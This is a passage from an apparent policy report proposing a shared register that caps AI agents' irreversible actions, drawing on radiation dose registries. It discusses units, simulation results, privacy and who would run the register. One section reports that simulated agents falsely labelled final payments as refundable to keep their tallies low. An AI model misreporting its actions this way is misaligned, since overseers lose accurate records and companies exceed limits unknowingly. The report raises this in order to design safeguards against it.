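These sums require actions to be measured in a common unit. Radiation protection has the millisievert, but AI has no equivalent that covers a payment, a deleted file and a leaked medical record. If operator A assigns 5 units to deleting a customer database and operator B assigns 50, their figures can't be meaningfully added.

Charges were hard to set even in the purchasing simulation, which used money. When charges were half the correct level, the company exceeded its limit in 32 percent of runs while its ledger showed nothing wrong. When they were four times too high, only 5 percent of the proposed spending went through. Adding up charges can also underestimate the total when losses have a common cause. When the price alert also made it harder to recover money from cancelled orders, the company exceeded its limit in 59 percent of runs because the ledger was still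 based on the ordinary recovery rate.

*The Irreversibility Budget* suggests keeping separate totals for losses that can't be converted into one another, such as money, lost data, interrupted services and legal exposure. Radiation rules offer a partial precedent, with separate limits for the skin and the eyes. A register could also start by counting one well-defined action, such as payments to new recipients. This count would miss most kinds of harm, but operators could at least agree on what they were counting.

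### Logs written by interested parties

A dosimetry service reads a worker's badge and normally has no stake in the result. An AI operator, however, logs its own system's actions, and it could lose a customer or face an investigation if the total is high. It could leave actions out, or record them as a type that adds less to the total. In the simulation, agents that falsely labelled final payments as refundable pushed the company over its limit in 77 percent of runs.

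The proposed remedy takes the choice of label away from the agent. A trusted registry would identify the type of action from the tool used, the request sent and the receipt that later confirmed what happened. If the registry couldn't tell, it would apply the highest charge that might fit. This protects a company from its own agents, but a dishonest company could still send false information to a shared register because it controls the reporting software.

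Records kept by the other party to a transaction could help with that. A bank's list of payments should match the operator's log, just as a worker's alarm dosimeter should roughly match the badge worn beside it. An auditor could compare a random sample of the two. This would be easy for payments but much harder for actions that leave no trace outside the operator's systems.

### Confidential records and competition law

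Even a total count can reveal business information. If B learns that X has used 80 units, only 10 of them through B, it knows that X gives most of its work to B's competitors. A register that returns only yes or no reveals less, but an operator could still work out the total by asking whether 19 units would fit, then 20, then 21. Reserving the units whenever a query succeeds, and limiting how often an operator can cancel, would make this harder.

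Cryptography might eventually allow an operator to prove that a user is below a limit without disclosing the user's total. Ammann mentions such methods for safety proofs that one organisation needs to check without seeing another's secrets, and says they need more work. Applying them to running totals is this report's inference.

Competition law adds another risk. A database that showed operators how much business their competitors do could look like rivals exchanging sensitive information. Refusing a customer because of a jointly agreed limit might also look like a boycott. An independent body that collected the data, set the limits and returned only a yes or no would probably be safer than having rivals send each other figures about shared customers.

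### Who would run the register

Blycha and colleagues want governments involved in an independent legal registry, but leave open how it should be governed. In Europe, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act but isn't tasked with keeping running totals. It might still seem a natural choice to run the registry, because the July 2026 regulation gives it sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems whose supplier also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can also demand information, and can fine a company that refuses up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

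A register that covered only the systems the AI Office supervises would also be incomplete, because firms that build agents on another company's model generally remain under national authorities. It could list the four payments user X made through a large developer but omit the other five, made through a smaller firm. The US national dose database similarly omits radiographers whose employers hold state licences.

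An industry body could cover both kinds of firm, but it would have to persuade them to join. Japan's nuclear operators pay for a dose registry because they all depend on contractors who move between their plants. AI operators have less reason to pay, because a member would sometimes have to turn away a customer for what the customer did elsewhere, and a competitor outside the scheme could take the business. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas a tool that lets a user supervise an agent works even if nobody else adopts it.

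The services that agents use could put pressure on operators to join. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. A bank could go further and refuse any agent's payment without a valid reservation, as a British site can refuse a classified contractor who arrives without a passbook. Operators would then have to join for their agents to make payments.

Letting the register grant reservations would give it far more power than a dose registry has. Health Canada can tell the regulator that a worker has exceeded a limit, but it doesn't decide day to day whether the worker may enter a plant. A register that grants reservations could stop all of a company's agents at every operator at once, by mistake, under political pressure or because it had been hacked. Users would need a quick way to challenge a wrong total. A radiation worker can wait weeks for a correction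 and still be paid for other work, but a shop whose agents handle all its orders might lose a day's sales before anyone read its complaint.
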